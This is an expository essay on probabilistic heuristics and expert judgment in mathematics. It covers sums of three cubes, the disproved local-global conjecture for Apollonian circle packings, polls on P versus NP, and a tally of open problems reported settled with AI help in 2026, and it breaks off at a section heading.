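A whole number k cannot equal x³ + y³ + z³, where x, y and z are whole numbers that may be negative, if k leaves remainder 4 or 5 on division by 9. Every cube leaves remainder 0, 1 or 8, and a remainder of 8 is equivalent to −1, so a sum of three cubes is always within 3 of a multiple of 9.

The heuristic estimates how many solutions the other k have by counting triples whose largest member, ignoring signs, is between B and 2B. Up to constant factors, there are B³ such triples, and the sums of their cubes lie in an interval of length B³. Each doubling of B should therefore add the same number of solutions for a given k, on average, so the expected count up to B grows like ln B. This is the borderline case of Mazur's calculation, where the exponent is zero. The expected count grows without bound, so k should have infinitely many solutions,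 but they may be extremely far apart.

The estimate can fail if the cubes have some further relation to k. For k = 0 it also predicts infinitely many solutions without a common factor, but by Fermat's Last Theorem the only ones are 1, −1 and 0 in some order. For k = 2 it predicts far too few, because (1 + 6t³)³ + (1 − 6t³)³ − (6t²)³ = 2 for every whole number t.

In 1992 Roger Heath-Brown conjectured that every k has infinitely many solutions unless it leaves remainder 4 or 5 when divided by 9. He also predicted the density of solutions for each k as a fixed constant times one correction for each prime, much like Hardy and Littlewood's formula for twin primes. The correction for the prime 3 shows which k should be hardest. The remainder of x³ when divided by 9 depends only on the remainder of x when divided by 3, so there are 27 cases for x, y and z together.

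| Remainder of k on division by 9 | 0 | 1 or 8 | 2 or 7 | 3 or 6 | 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases out of 27 that give this remainder (each) | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Numbers that leave remainder 3 or 6 when divided by 9 should have only a third as many solutions as average, other things being equal. The searches fit this prediction. Booker (2019), in *Cracking the problem with 33*, started from a list of 13 numbers below 1,000 with no known solution, all of which leave remainder 3 or 6.

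### The searches and the predicted densities

Early researchers had little idea what to expect. In 1953 Mordell asked whether x³ + y³ + z³ = k has any solutions for k = 3 besides 1, 1, 1 and 4, 4, −5. Three years later, according to *Power values of power sums* (2023), he wrote that he knew nothing about the equation beyond those two solutions. Miller and Woollett ran the first computer search in 1954, for k up to 100. In 1964 another group still had 70 unresolved numbers below 1,000, and Bernstein lists them in a history of the problem. Later searches found solutions for 63 of the 70.

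The last two undecided numbers below 100 were 33 and 42. Sander Huisman's *Newer sums of three cubes* (2016) extended the search to numbers up to 10¹⁵ and found a solution for 74, but none for these two. Booker then used a method that is faster when searching for a single k. It relies on the fact that x + y always divides x³ + y³, which equals k − z³. The method goes through the possible sizes d of x + y, finds each z for which d divides z³ − k, and checks whether a certain number is a square, in which case x and y are whole numbers. The work grows roughly in proportion to the limit on the smallest of the three numbers, and the other two can be much larger.

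With a limit of 10¹⁶ and about 23 core-years of computing (one processor core running for 23 years), Booker found

33 = 8,866,128,975,287,528³ − 8,778,405,442,862,239³ − 2,736,111,468,807,040³.

The same search found nothing for 42. Later in 2019, Booker and Sutherland (2020), in *On a question of Mordell*, ran an improved version on a network of about 500,000 volunteers' computers and found

42 = 80,435,758,145,817,515³ + 12,602,123,297,335,631³ − 80,538,738,812,075,974³.

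They also found a third solution for k = 3, whose largest number has 21 digits. These searches together took several hundred core-years.

Numbers like 42 are a biased test of Heath-Brown's densities, because they became famous after searches repeatedly failed to find solutions for them. His density for 42 gives an expected 3.9 solutions up to 10¹⁵, but there are none in that range. If solutions occur independently, the chance of there being none is about 2%.

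Choosing the numbers by their densities is fairer. Booker and Sutherland list the ten values of k up to 1,000 with the smallest densities, leaving out multiples of cubes. Up to 10¹⁵, these ten numbers should have 12.8 solutions in total, and Huisman's data contain 11. If solutions occur independently, about 2.8 of the ten numbers should have no solution in that range, and four have none.

The comparison over all k up to 1,000 is much more precise. The densities predict about 6,284 solutions between 10^7.5 and 10^15, and Booker and Sutherland's plot of Huisman's data has 6,256 points in this range. The running count stays within 42 of a straight line with the predicted slope. Booker and Sutherland fitted only the line's height to the data.

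The smallest unresolved number is 114, which was still open in July 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Finding three integer cubes that sum to 114*. Its density is 0.058, about half that of 42. Epoch AI estimates that the searches so far had about an 8% chance of finding nothing. In the same model, a search T times as far would have about a T^(−0.058) chance of still finding nothing. An even chance of success would require searching about 140,000 times as far, and the computing time would grow by nearly the same factor.

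So the failure to find a solution for 114 is only slight evidence against Heath-Brown's conjecture. No finite search could refute the conjecture, because it can't rule out solutions beyond the range searched. Even a number with known solutions might have no more. Epoch AI's *Sum of Three Cubes* lists finding a fourth solution for k = 3 as another open problem.

### Circles with whole-number curvatures

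An Apollonian circle packing, named after the Greek geometer Apollonius of Perga, starts with three circles that touch each other, inside a larger circle that touches all three. Each gap between three touching circles has room for exactly one circle that touches all of them. The packing is the result of filling every gap with such a circle, then filling the smaller gaps this creates, and so on forever.

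The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius, so small circles have large curvatures. The outer circle has a negative curvature by convention. René Descartes found that the curvatures of four circles that all touch each other satisfy

(a + b + c + d)² = 2(a² + b² + c² + d²).

For given a, b and c, this equation has two solutions for d, which add up to 2(a + b + c). So if the first four curvatures are whole numbers, all the rest are too. For example, one packing starts with −3, 5, 8 and 8. Replacing one of the 8s gives 2(−3 + 5 + 8) − 8 = 12, replacing the 5 gives 21, and replacing the −3 gives 45.

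Local obstructions rule out many curvatures. In this packing, every curvature leaves remainder 0, 5, 8, 12, 20 or 21 on division by 24. Across all packings whose curvatures have no common factor, six such lists are possible. Elena Fuchs proved that remainders on division by 24 account for all the local obstructions.

A probabilistic heuristic predicts that all but finitely many of the remaining numbers appear as curvatures. Alex Kontorovich and Hee Oh proved that the number of circles with curvature up to x grows like x^1.3057, while the number of allowed curvatures grows only like x. The average number of circles per allowed curvature therefore grows like x^0.3057, roughly doubling each time x increases tenfold. If the circles were distributed at random among the allowed curvatures, the chance that a number n is missing would be about e^(−c × n^0.3057) for some positive constant c. These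 chances have a finite sum, so the expected number of missing curvatures is finite.

Ronald Graham, Jeffrey Lagarias and three colleagues proposed a conjecture of this kind in 2003. In *Some experiments with integral Apollonian circle packings*, Fuchs and Sanden (2010) stated precisely what became known as the local-global conjecture: in each packing, every large enough whole number with an allowed remainder is a curvature. They tested it on two packings. In the "bugeye" packing, which starts with −1, 2, 2 and 3, they found no allowed numbers missing above a million. In the "coins" packing, which starts with −11, 21, 24 and 28, some allowed numbers above 100 million were missing. They took this to mean that the last exception was larger still.

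Bourgain and Kontorovich then proved in *On the Local-Global Conjecture for integral Apollonian gaskets* (2012) that almost every allowed number appears, meaning that the share of allowed numbers that are missing tends to zero. In Quanta Magazine's *Two Students Unravel a Widely Believed Math Conjecture* (2023), one of the people who disproved the conjecture said that many papers had been treating it as fact, and Fuchs said that she had really believed it.

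### A reciprocity law that excludes squares

Summer Haag, Clyde Kertzer, James Rickards and Katherine Stange, at the University of Colorado Boulder, disproved the conjecture in *The local-global conjecture for Apollonian circle packings is false* (2023). They showed that the packing that starts with circles of curvature −3, 5, 8 and 8 contains no square curvatures.

Their argument uses quadratic reciprocity, which Carl Friedrich Gauss proved. For a prime p that does not divide a, let the sign of a modulo p be +1 if a leaves the same remainder as some square on division by p, and −1 otherwise. Modulo 5, for example, 1 and 4 have sign +1, and 2 and 3 have sign −1. For a composite modulus, the sign is the product of the signs for its prime factors, counting repeated factors. If a and b are odd positive numbers with no common factor, and at least one of them leaves remainder 1 on division by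 4, then the sign of a modulo b equals the sign of b modulo a. An extended definition of the sign also covers even curvatures and the negative curvature.

1. Take the circle with curvature 5. The circles that touch it have curvatures 2x² + 2xy + 13y² − 5, where x and y are whole numbers with no common factor. For example, x = 1 and y = 0 give −3, and x = y = 1 gives 12. This expression differs from 2(x + 3y)² by a multiple of 5. Twice a square leaves remainder 0, 2 or 3 on division by 5, so every neighbour's curvature that is not a multiple of 5 has sign −1 modulo 5.
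2. The same thing happens at every circle. If its curvature is n, all neighbouring curvatures that share no factor with n have the same sign modulo n. Call this the sign of the circle. The circle with curvature 5 has sign −1.
3. Suppose two touching circles have curvatures a and b with no common factor. One circle's sign is the sign of b modulo a, and the other's is the sign of a modulo b. Every curvature in this packing leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4, so by reciprocity the two signs are equal.
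4. A chain of touching circles connects any two circles in the packing. One can choose the chain so that consecutive curvatures never share a factor, adding extra circles where necessary. All circles in the packing therefore have sign −1.
5. A circle with curvature m² would have sign +1, because every prime factor of m² occurs an even number of times and the signs cancel. So the packing has no such circle.

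The squares of multiples of 6, such as 36, 144 and 324, have allowed remainders on division by 24, but none of them appears. A similar argument excludes every number of the form 6m², including 24, 96 and 216, which also have allowed remainders. These exceptions are infinitely many, so the local-global conjecture is false for this packing.

The random model left out the relation between different primes. *An illustrated introduction to the arithmetic of Apollonian circle packings* (Stange, 2024) contrasts the Chinese remainder theorem with quadratic reciprocity. Under the Chinese remainder theorem, a number's remainders modulo different primes are independent in a certain sense, while quadratic reciprocity describes a deep way in which different primes interact. Checking local obstructions one modulus at a time cannot reveal a constraint that comes from this interaction.

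Haag and colleagues sorted packings into 14 types by their remainders and signs. Twelve types have infinite families of missing curvatures. Most of these families are squares multiplied by 1, 2, 3 or 6. In some types, a similar law for fourth powers rules out fourth powers and certain multiples of them. The bugeye packing belongs to one of the two types with no known obstruction.

### What could have warned people

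The coins packing contained evidence against the prediction, but it was hard to see. All squares and all numbers of the form 3m² are missing from the packing. Up to 10¹⁰, these make up 78,867 of the 2.5 billion numbers that the remainders allow, or about one in 32,000. Bourgain and Kontorovich's theorem easily allows this many exceptions, since it only limits the share of numbers that are missing.

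The coins packing also has 21,003 other missing numbers up to 10¹⁰, the largest about 176 million. The two missing families contain only 7,886 allowed numbers up to 100 million, and the other exceptions in that range make the pattern harder to recognise. Fuchs and Sanden could therefore reasonably think that the exceptions they saw would soon stop.

The packing that starts with −3, 5, 8 and 8 would have been a much better test. Up to 10¹⁰, it has 37,078 missing numbers in the two families and only 676 others, none larger than about 3.1 million. A list of its missing curvatures between there and 10¹⁰ would have contained only squares and six times squares.

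Totals and averages did not reveal the missing curvatures. In a separate calculation about prime curvatures, Fuchs and Sanden noted that the number of circles with square curvature up to x is at most a constant times x. This is negligible compared with x^1.3057, so squares could safely be ignored in a total. But the coins packing has no circles with square curvature, which is enough to refute the conjecture. *Prime and thickened prime components in Apollonian circle packings* (2024) similarly points out that the average number of circles per allowed curvature can grow without limit while infinitely many allowed curvatures have none.

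The team noticed the pattern when they sorted the data by remainder, though they were not trying to test the conjecture. Rickards had written a program to find which pairs of curvatures occur together in some packing, and Haag made a separate plot for each pair of remainders on division by 24. With curvatures up to 1,000, the plots looked normal. With curvatures up to 10,000, one plot had regular rows and columns of gaps, and Rickards first suspected a bug in his code. The gaps showed that 24m² and 8n² never occur in the same packing if n is not a multiple of 3.

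Number theorists also had a theoretical reason for caution, because they already knew equations that have no local obstruction and still have no solutions. Stange gives Ernst Selmer's example 3x³ + 4y³ + 5z³ = 0, whose only whole-number solution is x = y = z = 0. Reciprocity laws explain many failures of this kind. But a search for such an obstruction in Descartes's equation itself would have found nothing, because the packings together contain every whole number. The obstruction appears only within a single packing, whose circles all have the same sign.

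For sums of three cubes, mathematicians have already checked the effect of reciprocity. In 1985, J. W. S. Cassels used a reciprocity law for cubes to prove that in every solution for k = 3, the three numbers leave the same remainder on division by 9. Jean-Louis Colliot-Thélène and Olivier Wittenberg later showed that similar restrictions exclude some combinations of remainders for every k, but never rule out all solutions. Heath-Brown's conjecture has therefore passed a check that nobody had made for individual packings before 2023, though some other hidden structure could still make it false.

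In the three-cubes model, a number with infinitely many solutions can easily have none up to 10¹⁵. In the packing model, by contrast, larger numbers are less and less likely to be missing, so exceptions that continue indefinitely need an explanation.

### The repaired conjecture

Haag and colleagues now conjecture that each packing has only finitely many missing curvatures outside the families they identified, but nobody has proved this. They tested the conjecture on 42 packings, three of each type, up to limits between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². They chose each limit to be more than ten times the largest missing curvature outside those families.

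The evidence is much stronger for some packings than for others. The bugeye packing has 61 missing numbers up to 10¹⁰, and the largest is 97,287. The packing that starts with −16, 29, 36 and 45 has 80,256 unexplained missing numbers in the same range, and the largest is about 927 million, nearly a tenth of the search limit.

A very sparse family could be hard to find from data alone among so many exceptions. For example, the packing that starts with −8, 12, 25 and 25 is missing four families based on fourth powers. Up to 10¹⁰, these families contain only 850 numbers, compared with 47,070 unexplained exceptions.

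Like the repaired rule for class groups, the new version came after people had seen where the old one failed. Related packings suggest there may be more kinds of obstruction to find. *The Local-Global Conjecture is False for Generalized Circle Packings* (2025) extends the disproof to packings based on other arrangements of circles. In the examples known by then, the fixed multiplier of a missing family, such as the 6 in 6n², had only prime factors that also produced local obstructions. *Eisenstein circle packings and the Eisenpint Schmidt arrangement* (2026) describes packings that break this pattern, because they can be missing 6n² or 3(2n + 1)² even though the prime 3 produces no local obstruction.

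However, Kontorovich proved in 2019 that the original kind of conjecture holds for Soddy sphere packings, a three-dimensional version of the circle problem.

The disproof has also made some mathematicians less sure of Zaremba's conjecture. A continued fraction is a fraction written as a nested series of whole numbers, and the conjecture is that every whole number is the denominator of some fraction whose continued fraction uses only the numbers 1 to 5. Bourgain and Kontorovich proved this for almost all denominators, but their similar theorem for circle packings did not rule out infinitely many exceptions.

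## Expert opinion tested by the results of 2026

Many number theorists believed the local-global conjecture for circle packings, but a random model also supported it, so its failure is weak evidence about expert judgment alone. To test that judgment, we need opinions that were not based on a model, preferably recorded before anyone knew the answer. A few are preserved in polls and bets. AI systems settled so many open problems in 2026 that we can also check some informal expectations, although people wrote down several of these only after the problems were settled.

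### Three polls on P versus NP

The P versus NP problem is the question of whether two classes of yes-or-no problems are the same. P contains the problems that are easy to solve, and NP contains those for which a proposed proof of "yes" is easy to check. "Easy" means that an algorithm needs at most a fixed power of n steps for an input of length n. The computer scientist William Gasarch polled his field on it three times. His third report, published in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, compares the results.

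| Published | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Everyone else | P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 30 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 14 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 0 | 88% |

The share of all respondents who chose P ≠ NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 88% in 2019, mostly because fewer people were undecided. In 2002, 22 people said they didn't know. In 2012 only two did, although people still answered in their own words. In 2019 everyone chose a side, possibly because Gasarch had switched to an online form that offered only yes or no and a comment box. Among people who chose a side, opinion hardly changed across the three polls.

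The form also seems to have produced disagreement on a related question, whether P = BPP. BPP is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve quickly if it may toss coins and occasionally make a mistake. All 13 people who answered in 2012 thought the classes were equal, but 33 of the 94 who answered in 2019 thought they were different. In Computational Complexity's *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now* (2019), Gasarch suggests that the form led people to vote even if they didn't really know. Among those he regarded as experts, 98% chose P = BPP, compared with 60% of the others.

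None of the polls used a random sample. For the first, Gasarch (2002) posted to theory newsgroups and emailed theorists whose addresses he had. He also decided who counted as an expert. He reports that in 2019, 99% of the experts and 87% of the others chose P ≠ NP, but these can't both be exact shares of the 124 respondents. A share of 99% would need at least 67 experts, with one dissenter among them. That would leave 14 dissenters among at most 57 others, or about 25% instead of the 13% his figures imply. Gasarch calls his percentages approximate, so it is safest to read the 99% as "nearly all".

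These percentages show how many respondents chose each answer, not how confident they were. If every respondent had been only 60% confident that P ≠ NP, all of them would still have chosen it. Some were much surer. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he believed it on roughly the same grounds as he believed that a giant dancing marmoset from Venus would not eat him the next day.

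The belief that P ≠ NP rests largely on failed searches. A fast algorithm for any one of thousands of known problems in NP would prove P = NP, and nobody has found one in half a century. Donald Knuth, whom Gasarch lists among the serious people who think P = NP, pointed out in 2019 that P = NP requires only that a fast algorithm exist, not that anyone know it. If such an algorithm could be too complicated to find, the failed searches are weaker evidence.

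Complexity theorists have also tried a random model. In 1981 Charles Bennett and John Gill gave every algorithm free access to the same infinite table of random bits, and proved that P and NP then differ with probability 1. They proposed that when a statement of this kind holds with a random table, it also holds without one. About ten years later Adi Shamir proved that two other classes, IP and PSPACE, are equal, although they differ with probability 1 when algorithms have a random table. Because the proposal fails in this case, Bennett and Gill's result is only weak evidence that P and NP differ without the table.

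OpenAI's results of October 2026 settled several related problems but left P versus NP open, so predictions about its answer and timing remain untested. Two-thirds of the 2019 respondents expected a solution before 2100. When Gasarch asked which other problem they most wanted solved, four people named the Riemann hypothesis and two named the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, and Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude, that November.

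Gasarch also asked people who believed P ≠ NP to imagine three leading theorists telling them that somebody had settled the question, but not which way. Of the 89 who answered, 72 stuck with P ≠ NP and 17 switched to P = NP. Gasarch would have switched, because one clever algorithm could prove P = NP tomorrow, whereas a proof of P ≠ NP seems far away. Some respondents objected that the theorists he named all believed P ≠ NP.

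Bayes's formula supports Gasarch's reasoning. Suppose someone has a credence of 99% in P ≠ NP, but thinks a solution this soon would be 100 times as likely if P = NP. If they hear only that the problem has been solved, their credence should drop to about 50%. The same bias towards easily proved answers affects any list of recently settled problems.

### A bet about random graphs

In the late 1980s Noga Alon and Peter Sarnak made a bet about networks, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Proof Settles Decades-Old Bet About Connected Networks* (2025). A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by edges, and in a d-regular graph every point has d edges. A graph's adjacency matrix is a table with a 1 for each pair of joined points and a 0 for every other pair. For a d-regular graph, its largest eigenvalue is d. If the other eigenvalues are small, the graph is well connected, and a random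 walk along the edges soon reaches every part of it.

Alon and Ravi Boppana showed that in large d-regular graphs, the second-largest eigenvalue can't be much smaller than 2√(d−1). Sarnak, Alexander Lubotzky and Ralph Phillips used deep number theory to build graphs whose eigenvalues, other than d and possibly −d, all lie between −2√(d−1) and 2√(d−1). They called these optimal networks Ramanujan graphs.

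Sarnak bet that almost no regular graphs are Ramanujan, because Ramanujan graphs were so hard to construct. Alon bet that almost all are, because random graphs often have optimal properties that are hard to achieve by design. Neither remembers the bet clearly, so this record of their opinions is a reconstruction. Alon says they didn't agree on what they were betting on, and Sarnak doesn't recall the event.

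Random matrix theory gives a different answer from either man's, in four steps.

1. Replace the adjacency matrix with a symmetric matrix whose entries are random draws from a bell curve. The range that contains almost all its eigenvalues has sharp edges, which correspond to −2√(d−1) and 2√(d−1) in the graph.
2. The largest eigenvalue of the random matrix varies around the upper edge according to the Tracy–Widom distribution. In suitable units, this has an average of −1.21 and a standard deviation of 1.27, where 0 is the edge. About 83% of the distribution lies below 0.
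3. The graph's second-largest eigenvalue should therefore be below 2√(d−1) with probability 0.83. By symmetry, its smallest eigenvalue should be above −2√(d−1) with the same probability.
4. If the two events are independent, both happen with probability 0.83 × 0.83, or about 0.69.

Huang, McKenzie and Yau (2024), in *Ramanujan Property and Edge Universality of Random Regular Graphs*, proved this for every fixed d ≥ 3 as the number of vertices grows. Their proof establishes the independence used in the fourth step, which most heuristics have to assume.

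The bet depended on tiny differences. In a random 3-regular graph with a million points, one Tracy–Widom unit is about 0.00004, while the bound, 2√(d−1), is 2.83. Joel Friedman had already proved Alon's conjecture that almost all regular graphs come as close to the bound as one likes, so for most practical purposes Alon was right. Alon told Quanta Magazine that he was "a little bit more correct" because the proportion of Ramanujan graphs is more than half.

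An earlier numerical study chose the right random model and still predicted the wrong proportion. Miller, Novikoff and Sabelli, in *The Distribution of the Largest Non-trivial Eigenvalues*, computed eigenvalues for 1,000 random graphs of each size they tested, up to 50,000 points, and found that the Tracy–Widom distribution fitted well. In their data, the distance between the average eigenvalue and the bound seemed to shrink faster than the standard deviation. In the limit, the bound would then coincide with the average. About 52% of the distribution lies below its average, and 0.52 × 0.52 is 0.27, so they predicted that 27% of non-bipartite graphs are Ramanujan. (A bipartite graph is one whose points split into two groups with edges only between the groups.)

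Both quantities actually shrink at the same rate, so the bound stays nearly one standard deviation above the average. A later paper repeated the 27% figure, which Huang and Yau corrected in a footnote to *Edge Universality of Random Regular Graphs of Growing Degrees* (2023).

We can score these predictions as credences that a large random regular graph is Ramanujan, using the Brier score, where lower is better. A constant forecast of 69% averages 0.21. Alon's "almost all" scores about 0.31, Miller and colleagues' 27% scores 0.39, and Sarnak's "almost none" scores about 0.69. An uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than all three predictions.

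### Eight problems settled in 2026

AI-generated or AI-assisted work settled all of the following questions between May and December 2026.

| Statement | What experts expected | Main grounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture: for every ε > 0, a large number n of points in the plane has fewer than n^(1+ε) pairs exactly 1 apart | True | Failed searches for a better arrangement | False (May) |
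| Jacobian conjecture: a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse | No clear majority | Special cases, failed searches | False in three or more dimensions (July) |
| Three-dimensional fluid flows that start smooth and obey the Navier–Stokes equations stay smooth | No clear majority | Partial results on both sides | False (September) |
| Unique Games Conjecture: even rough solutions to certain puzzles are hard to find | Divided | Partial results on both sides | True (October) |
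| L = BPL: coin tosses do not help algorithms that have very little memory | True | Partial results | True (October) |
| Unitary synthesis: with the right lookup table, a quantum computer can carry out any operation quickly | False | Failed searches for a method | True (October) |
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers, or taking the Fourier transform of n values, needs about n log n steps | True | No faster method in decades | False (October) |
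| Invariant subspace problem: every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace into itself | Divided | Theorems for special operators, counterexamples in other spaces | False (December) |

**The unit distance conjecture.** Paul Erdős made this conjecture in 1946 after studying square grids. A point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking a large n-point grid so that this distance becomes 1 therefore gives about 8n pairs at distance 1. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs in larger grids. As n grows, the number of pairs can exceed any fixed multiple of n, but not n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε > 0.

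OpenAI explains Erdős's grid in terms of the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers. The company's model found better arrangements using larger number systems of this kind. Quanta Magazine reports in *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* that mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture and that the counterexample surprised them.

People had made serious attempts on the problem. About five weeks before the disproof, the mathematician Thomas Bloom published a list of ten Erdős problems and included this one as an example of a problem that had resisted intensive study, according to vzocca's *A Discovery by Accident?*. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to disprove it, as eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* mentions. So attempts to prove it and to disprove it had both failed, but nobody had successfully applied the relevant part of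 number theory.

The sum-product conjecture, a related belief, holds that if we add and multiply all pairs from a set of n numbers, either the sums or the products must take nearly n² different values. Bloom and three colleagues soon disproved a version for real numbers, using techniques related to the model's. The version for whole numbers is still open. This error and the previous one should not count as independent, because experts had overlooked similar constructions in both cases.

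**The Jacobian conjecture.** The Jacobian determinant measures how a map stretches or shrinks small regions. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). The conjecture dates from 1939. In 1983 Tzuong-Tsieng Moh proved it for two-variable maps of degree up to 100, but his proof didn't cover maps in three variables.

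Epoch AI reports that on 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions and said he had discovered it using Claude Fable 5. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives counterexamples in every higher dimension. The result does not settle the two-dimensional case.

The **Navier–Stokes equations** describe the flow of fluids such as water. In 2014, Terence Tao showed that a modified version of them can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow develops infinite speeds after a finite time. This was some evidence that the real equations might do the same. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's proof that they do as one of the breakthroughs that show what AI systems can now achieve.

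The existence of a smooth or singular solution is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In August, OpenAI's Noam Brown wrote that the company had not yet solved any of them, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The blow-up result came out in September.

Subhash Khot proposed the **Unique Games Conjecture** in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which many variables each take one of k values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of either determines the value of the other. If all the constraints can hold at once, it is easy to find a solution by trying each value for one variable and following the links. Khot conjectured that for large k, it is as hard as any problem in NP to distinguish puzzles in which 99% of the constraints can hold from puzzles in which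 at most 1% can.

Experts had evidence on both sides. In 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm for these puzzles that is much faster than trying every possibility, which made some people doubt the conjecture. In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra proved a weaker version. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, recalls that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, never doubted the conjecture, although many of her colleagues did. The proof comes with a Lean certificate, but hardly anyone understood the proof the day after its release.

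**L = BPL.** L is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. BPL is the corresponding class for algorithms that may also toss coins and occasionally err. Aaronson writes that the truth of L = BPL "was never in serious doubt". Gasarch was a little less certain in 2019. He wrote that L = RL, a slightly weaker statement, seemed harder to prove than it had ten years earlier, and added, "Maybe it's not true!" This may have been only a passing thought, but it shows why opinions recorded in advance are more useful than recollections.

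**Unitary synthesis.** Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed this problem in 2007, and Aaronson says the answer is the opposite of what most experts expected. Simple counting did not support their expectation, since an operation on n quantum bits is specified by about 4ⁿ numbers and a lookup table with 3n-bit addresses can hold 8ⁿ answers. The difficulty was using that information quickly.

**The n log n barrier.** A similar belief about multiplication had failed before. In 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, as the school method does. His student Anatoly Karatsuba found a faster method within a week. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the limit was n log n, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that reaches it.

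The new algorithms take roughly n(log n)^0.9999999999999 steps, though Aaronson gives the number of 9s only approximately. By that formula, the improvement over n log n reaches a factor of 2 only when log n has about three trillion digits. No computer experiment could have revealed that n log n was not the limit.

**The invariant subspace problem.** In ordinary complex spaces of two or more dimensions, every linear operator maps some line through the origin into itself. Such a line is an example of an invariant subspace. Hilbert spaces extend this geometry to infinitely many dimensions. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read published operators without invariant subspaces on other infinite-dimensional spaces. In 2023 Enflo posted a paper claiming that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that Anthropic posted a five-page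 counterexample to this claim, by Claude, on 2 December 2026.

### Why random models played no part

None of these eight expectations was based on an explicit random model. Random models describe typical objects, such as a typical regular graph, but the unit distance conjecture is about the best possible arrangement of points, and randomly placed points would almost certainly have no pairs at distance exactly 1. Likewise, we would learn nothing about the fastest way to multiply from a random computer program. The failures of 2026 are therefore not evidence against the models that number theorists use for primes or class groups.

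Experts had a clear majority view on four of the eight questions, and were right only about L = BPL. In the other three, they expected that no better arrangement, method or algorithm existed, mainly because nobody had found one. These errors are a reason to be less sure of other beliefs that rest on failed searches, including P ≠ NP, although the search for a fast NP algorithm has been much broader, since finding one for any of thousands of problems would have been enough. Four cases are too few to measure how reliable experts are, particularly as surprising results attract more attention.

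### How many conjectures are false?

Famous successes alone don't show how often attempts succeed, because they leave out the failures. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents a selection of results, and Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. Epoch AI gives this problem in *About FrontierMath* as one reason for building a fixed set of open problems on which it can record failures too.

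Jenne and colleagues instead drew a random sample. They collected conjectures from mathematics papers posted online since February 2026, used language models to remove those already settled, and picked one conjecture from each of 200 random papers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried each one first. The conjectures it left unresolved went to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and then to GPT-6 Astra Pro, along with the earlier attempts.

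The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. No expert checked them. A new instance of the same model reviewed each one and accepted 84%, but it may have made the same mistakes as the first. Even if every proposal were correct, the share of false conjectures could be anywhere from 35% to 73%, because 75 conjectures remained unresolved.

Some counterexamples worked only because the conjectures were loosely worded. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single point. Whoever posed those conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases. The reviewing models classed about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two rounds as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try.

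Counterexamples were much rarer in the set of results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, which Leech and colleagues analysed.

| | Jenne and colleagues' random sample | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 200 | about 4,000 |
| Results | 125 | 372 |
| Counterexamples | 70 | 78 |
| Counterexamples as a share of results | 56% | 21% |
| Checking | Review by the same model | Complete Lean certificates for 42% |

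The ages of the problems probably explain much of this difference. An author may put a new conjecture in a paper without trying hard to refute it. OpenAI chose major open problems, most of which mathematicians had already tested against the standard examples. Suppose 40 of 100 new conjectures are false, and over the next few decades people refute 35 of those and prove 30 of the true ones. That leaves 35 conjectures open, of which only 5, or 14%, are false.

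The results of the three rounds in the random sample fit this explanation. Counterexamples made up 60% of the proposed solutions in the first round and 58% in the second, but only 35% in the third, when only the harder conjectures remained. The third round produced 17 proposed solutions, so the drop is weak evidence. Five of the six counterexamples in that round needed a nontrivial change to known examples, according to the models that reviewed them.

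Wording also matters, because a well-known problem usually has a standard statement that many people have read closely, while a conjecture taken from a new paper may depend on an assumption stated several pages earlier. Jenne and colleagues had trouble extracting all of this context automatically, even with stronger models.

The two counts also measure slightly different things. Leech and colleagues count 78 explicit counterexamples, but a general argument can also disprove a conjecture, so more than 21% of OpenAI's results may be refutations. The 372 results include partial ones. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63%, about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. It had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 by the time of the analysis.

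Both figures depend on what current AI systems can solve, so neither is a base rate for open problems in general. Number theory, combinatorics and graph theory have suited these systems especially well. Even in those fields, success rates on established problems were low for most of the year. In May a Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%.

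### Pak's case for doubt

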